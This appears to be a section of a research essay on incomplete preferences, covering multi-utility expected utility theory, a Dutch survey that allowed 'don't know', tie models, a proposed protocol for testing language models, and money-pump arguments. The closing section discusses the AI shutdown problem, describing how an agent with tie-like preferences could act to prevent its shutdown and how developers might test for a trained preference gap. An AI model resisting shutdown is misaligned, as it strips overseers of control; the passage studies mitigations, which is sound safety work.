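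Take the recovery of 1,010 lost books (A+), the recovery of 1,000 (A), the survival of the reef (B) and a kayak (C). A respondent prefers A+ to A, A to C, and B to C, but can't rank the reef against either set of books. By transitivity she also prefers A+ to C, so she ranks four of the six pairs. Three complete rankings without ties agree with everything she has judged:

- B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ C
- A+ ≻ B ≻ A ≻ C
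- A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C

A forced-choice survey normally reports one of these, and which one depends on how she handles the two questions she has no answer to. Suppose she tosses a coin for each. Three of the four equally likely results give a ranking from the list. The fourth, in which she picks the reef over 1,010 books and 1,000 books over the reef, gives a cycle. A survey that asks about each pair once would therefore find transitive preferences three times in four.

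A more accurate record keeps only the four judgements she started with, which are the ones all three rankings share. Nishimura and Ok prove a general version of this for their model, in which an agent has a sure ranking and a complete table of observed choices. For any such agent, there is a set of orderings that all agree on exactly the judgements in the sure ranking. The table includes every judgement that at least one of these orderings supports, so an observer may see her pick the reef on one occasion and the books on another.

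### Utility functions that must all agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to compare some alternatives, and suggested that a theory without this assumption would need a utility with several dimensions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out such a theory. They replace the single utility function with a set U of functions, and the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q only if every function in the set agrees:

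p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for all u in U

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the agent has no ranking of the two. Two functions are enough for the books and the reef:

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (1,010 books) | 8 | 4 |
| A (1,000 books) | 7 | 3 |
| B (reef) | 4 | 8 |
| C (kayak) | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and everything above the kayak, but they rank the reef and the books differently. They also determine how wide the gap in her ordering is. A 40 percent chance of A+, with a kayak otherwise, is worth 3.2 by u₁ and 1.6 by u₂. Each figure is below the reef's value under the same function, so she prefers the reef. At 60 percent the figures are 4.8 and 2.4, and the two functions give different rankings. She can't rank the reef against any chance of A+ above 50 percent.

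Manolo (2002), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, sets out the two conditions the theorem needs besides transitivity. *Independence* requires that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. *Continuity* requires that a preference that holds for every lottery in a converging sequence also holds for the sequence's limit.

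Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Adding weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because if both functions rank one lottery above another, so does any weighted average of them. For example, an average with 55 percent of the weight on u₁ gives scores of 6.2, 5.2, 5.8 and 0, which is the middle ranking from the list above. So researchers shouldn't treat each function as a distinct part of the respondent with its own preferences, even if several orderings fit her answers better than one, as some work on language models suggests.

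A single function can match all her judgements, but it doesn't show which pairs she left unranked. Adding u₁ and u₂ gives 12 for A+, 10 for A, 12 for the reef and 0 for the kayak. These totals match all four of her judgements, but they also place the reef above 1,000 books and level with 1,010, rankings she never made. Manolo shows that such a function always exists under the theorem's conditions, and that nobody can recover the original preferences from it. The scores that researchers fit to a language model's forced choices are at best a function of this kind.

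Independence is open to dispute when preferences are incomplete. Suppose a restored cathedral scores 5 on both functions. She can't rank it against A+ (8 and 4) or against the reef (4 and 8). Yet a coin toss between A+ and the reef is worth 6 on both, so the theory implies that she prefers the coin toss to the cathedral, even though she prefers neither prize to the cathedral. Lederman (2023) defends a principle called Negative Dominance, which rules this out, and develops a consistent theory that gives up independence instead. This is a reason for a survey to ask about lotteries directly before inferring preferences over them from a set of functions.

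### Bounds on value

Recording a range of values takes less data than recording a set of functions. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) measures the gap in an agent's preferences around a gamble as the difference between the largest sum of money the agent would surely turn down for the gamble and the smallest sum it would surely take instead. If the two sums are equal, the gamble has a single price.

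They distinguish this from indifference by defining two options as indifferent only if every option better than either one is also better than the other. This definition generalizes the small improvement argument.

Recording only a range of values for each outcome loses some information. Someone who values 1,000 books at $30 to $50 might value 1,010 books at $30.30 to $50.50. These ranges overlap almost completely, even though she has no doubt that more books are better. The record therefore needs to include direct comparisons as well as ranges.

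### A survey that accepted "don't know"

For *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) collected ranges of *equivalent income* from 2,050 Dutch adults. A person's equivalent income is the income at which a life with perfect health and perfect social relations would be exactly as good as her own. Someone who can't compare her own life with such a life at some income levels has a range rather than a single equivalent income.

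Each respondent saw her own life, described by her income and scores out of 100 for her health and social relations, next to an imaginary life with perfect scores and half her income. She could pick either life or answer "I don't know". Suppose she has €1,800 a month and prefers her own life to the imaginary one at €900. The next question raises the imaginary income to €1,350, halfway between €900 and €1,800. If she answers "I don't know", the procedure stops and records a range of €900 to €1,800. If she keeps choosing, every answer halves the range, and after ten answers it is less than €2 wide.

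Twenty-six percent of respondents answered "I don't know" at some point. Burone and Decancq had already excluded 136 respondents who rushed through the survey, and they argue that the people who gave this answer were not simply inattentive. In every round, those who answered "I don't know" spent longer on the screen, on average, than those who chose a life. People in worse health gave this answer more often, which makes sense if a life in perfect health is harder to compare with their own.

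The answer also tended to come early, and 18 percent of the sample had given it by the fourth round. Tired respondents would give it late, and so would people with a definite equivalent income, because the questions get harder for them only as the offers approach that income.

Confusion is harder to rule out than laziness. Respondents who found the questions unclear were more likely to answer "I don't know", and confused people also take longer to answer. The survey asked which life people would choose "without a doubt" and didn't let them call two lives equally good, so some of the 26 percent may have thought the lives equally good or had only a weak preference. Because the procedure stops at the first "I don't know", the recorded range is only an upper bound on the gap.

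Many policies need a complete ranking anyway, for instance to find the worst-off tenth of the population. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure meeting four conditions must combine the two bounds as

value = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

The conditions require α to be the same for everyone but don't determine its value. With α at 0, 65 percent of the worst-off tenth had answered "I don't know", and many counted as badly off mainly because their ranges were wide. With α at 1, only 20 percent of the worst-off tenth had given that answer. Fewer than half the people in the worst-off tenth at one value of α were also in it at the other.

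The same arithmetic applies to outcomes, and the ranking again depends on α rather than on the respondent. The earlier respondent valued the reef at $20 to $60 and the books at $30 to $50. An α of 0 puts the books first, as her buying prices did, and an α of 1 puts the reef first. At one half, both are worth $40 and are recorded as tied.

### Why a tie model can't express a gap

Statisticians have had models that accept "no preference" as an answer since the 1960s. According to Agresti (1992), Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1967, and Davidson published a related model in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set out Davidson's version. Each outcome has a strength s, and the three possible answers have probabilities in these proportions:

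- x wins: s(x)
- y wins: s(y)
- tie: δ × √(s(x) × s(y))

The number δ controls how common ties are across the whole list. Two equally strong outcomes tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), so they tie half the time when δ is 2. For any δ, a tie is most likely when the two strengths are equal and becomes less likely as they differ more. Fitting the model therefore turns every "neither" into evidence that the two outcomes are about equally good.

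Firth and colleagues note that when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted strengths follow the order of a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. If the respondent answers "neither" on the two pairs she can't rank, and these count as ties, A+ gets 5 points, the reef 4, A 3 and the kayak 0. The fitted order is therefore A+ ≻ B ≻ A ≻ C, which places the reef between the two sets of books even though she used the "neither" option to avoid ranking it against either set.

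A very large δ can partly hide the problem. With δ at 1,000, A+ can beat A 95 percent of the time while the reef ties with each of them 88 percent of the time. This fits someone who has a single scale but notices only large differences. Adding B+, the reef with a few more surviving species, rules this out by the same argument as for Thurstone's model. If A+ beats A and B+ beats the original reef 95 percent of the time each, then for any δ, either A+ must beat the original reef or B+ must beat A at least 95 percent of the time.

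A model that assigns each outcome a single strength can't represent a missing preference between two outcomes. Researchers can still record it pair by pair if they collected it separately from ties. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people tick several gift-card bundles on a menu, and on menus of two they ticked both 16 percent of the time. Gerasimou counts this as indifference because the design assumes complete preferences, but someone who couldn't rank the bundles might also tick both.

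### A protocol for language models

These methods can be combined into a protocol for language models. Researchers have used them separately, mostly on people, but the combined protocol is untested.

1. **Offer separate answers.** Besides the two outcomes, the model can answer "equal" (a slight improvement to either would settle it), "incomparable" (it has considered both and can't rank them), "no preference" (it has no view about these outcomes) or "decline", with space for a reason.
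2. **Swap the order.** Researchers ask each question with the outcomes in both orders, and shuffle the labels of all six answers.
3. **Improve each outcome.** They compare A+ with B and B+ with A, and check that the model prefers each improvement to its original. They then repeat the comparisons with a large improvement, such as a million books.
4. **Use a second instrument.** They value both outcomes against a third good, such as a number of restored paintings, in the Dutch survey's format and from two different starting quantities.

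The second instrument should be of a different type from the first, because Hung found agreement only between similar instruments. The two starting quantities matter because the first offer can bias later answers towards it, as Burone and Decancq warn.

| Step | Tie | Incomparability | Protest | Absent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | "equal" | "incomparable" | "decline", with an objection | "no preference", or a choice that changes with the wording |
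| Swapped order | same answer | same answer | same answer | any choice follows the label or position |
| Slight improvement | improved outcome wins | still "incomparable" | still declines | makes no reliable difference |
| Large improvement | improved outcome wins | improved outcome usually wins | still declines | makes no reliable difference |
| Second instrument | narrow ranges in the same place | wide, overlapping ranges | declines, or answers if only the first format was objectionable | ranges move with the starting quantity |

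No single row identifies incomparability. A slight improvement has little effect both when the model can't rank two outcomes and when it has no view of them, so the large improvement has to distinguish these cases. Even that can fail, because a model with no view of either outcome may still react to a number as big as a million. The predictions for protests assume that the model objects to the whole subject. If it objects only to putting a price on lives, it may answer the questions in the first four rows normally and refuse the last.

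A model might also have learned to answer "incomparable" whenever a question sounds serious, much as one of Hosseini and colleagues' models overused "not enough information". Control pairs in which the descriptions are identical or one outcome is plainly better can detect some of this, especially if the outcomes involve lives.

The protocol needs seven comparisons for each pair, counting the improvements. With ten draws in each order, that makes 140 queries per pair before any valuation, or about 17 million for all 124,750 pairs in a list of 500 outcomes. To reduce this number, researchers could first run an ordinary forced-choice survey and then apply the protocol to pairs with win rates near one half. They should also include a random sample of the decisive pairs, because a model that uses a fixed rule where it has no preference will produce decisive win rates there too.

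Afterwards each pair gets a label. Preferences, ties and incomparable pairs go into the partial ordering. Protests and absent preferences are missing data and should be left out, since a model that declines to compare two outcomes may well have a ranking of them. Many pairs will probably match no column of the table and should be labeled "unclear".

### The money pump

Someone might object that the gaps in a partial ordering are noise and not worth recording. On this view, a capable agent has complete preferences, because others could exploit any gaps, so the gaps in today's models are defects that better training will remove. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more decisive could be read as support for this view.

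The argument from exploitation is easiest to see with cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers the kayak to the reef, the books to the kayak, and the reef to the books. If it starts with the reef, it will trade the reef for the kayak, the kayak for the books, and the books for a slightly worse version of the reef, which Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls a *souring* of the original. The agent preferred every trade but ended up with something worse than it started with.

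For gaps in preferences, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers A+ to A.
2. It can't rank the reef (B) against A+ or against A.
3. An agent may take either of two options that it can't rank.
4. So if it holds A+, it may swap it for B, and it may then swap B for A.
5. It now has A, although it could have kept A+.
6. Rational preferences never allow an agent to end up, by steps it could foresee, with something worse than it could have kept.

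If all of this holds, rational preferences have no gaps of this kind. But this money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because the agent was free to refuse either swap.

Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When it swaps A+ for B, it turns down A+. If someone then offers A, it refuses under this policy, because A is worse than A+. Refusing doesn't leave it with a worse option by its own standards, since it didn't prefer A to B. The policy amounts to restricting premise 3. Sami Petersen formalized the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), with a choice rule that keeps an agent with gaps from following a plan when it prefers another it could have followed.

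Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*, which forbids such policies. It holds that what is rational now depends only on the options still ahead. The principle has some appeal, because once the agent has given up A+, it is odd for A+ to still decide between B and A. But people often let options they have rejected affect later choices, without seeming irrational. Someone who turned down a job at £50,000 to stay where she is has a good reason not to take the same job at £45,000 a week later.

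Critics reply that an agent that always keeps B when offered A behaves just like one that prefers B to A, so the policy has in effect replaced the gap with a preference. This objection has some merit, because each refusal rules out everything worse than the refused option, and an agent that remembers many refusals might have few open choices left. Petersen examines how far his rule has this effect.

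Still, the two kinds of agent differ in how their history affects their choices. Suppose one copy of an agent swaps A+ for the reef, while another starts with the reef and has never been offered A+. Both are then offered A. If the agent prefers the reef to A, both copies refuse. If it has a gap and follows Thornley's policy, the copy that gave up A+ must refuse, but the other may accept. With a language model, researchers could run the first sequence in one conversation and the second in a fresh one. Ordinary surveys use a fresh conversation for every question, so the policy would not hide a gap from them. The policy also couldn't protect the model from losses spread over several conversations unless the model kept a record of what it had turned down.

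Even if the pump succeeds, it shows what an agent ought to be like, and training may not produce such an agent. A system loses something only if someone offers it those swaps in that order, and in this example it loses ten books. Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, rejected the axiom even as an ideal and called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Karni and Vierø). So a researcher who finds a gap has no good reason to assume that it is noise. The researcher can check by testing improved versions of both outcomes, for which noise in a single scale and a gap predict different results.

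### Gaps that developers might want

Some safety researchers would like to deliberately give AI systems incomplete preferences. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions several such proposals for the *shutdown problem*, the worry that a capable agent will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals afterwards. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would try to do well for as long as it runs, but would have no preference between running until Monday and running until Friday.

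The proposal depends on the lack of preference being a gap rather than a tie. Suppose an agent is indifferent between finishing three tasks by Monday and finishing five by Friday. If a sixth task becomes possible by Friday, the agent will prefer Friday and have a reason to prevent a shutdown on Monday. An agent with a gap would still have no preference between the two.

A developer who had trained such an agent would need to know which of the two it was. Forced choices between Monday and Friday might not distinguish them, but adding the sixth task and asking again would. The developer would also have to repeat the test after further training, because the gap could close as the agent became more capable if the money-pump argument is right about what competence requires.
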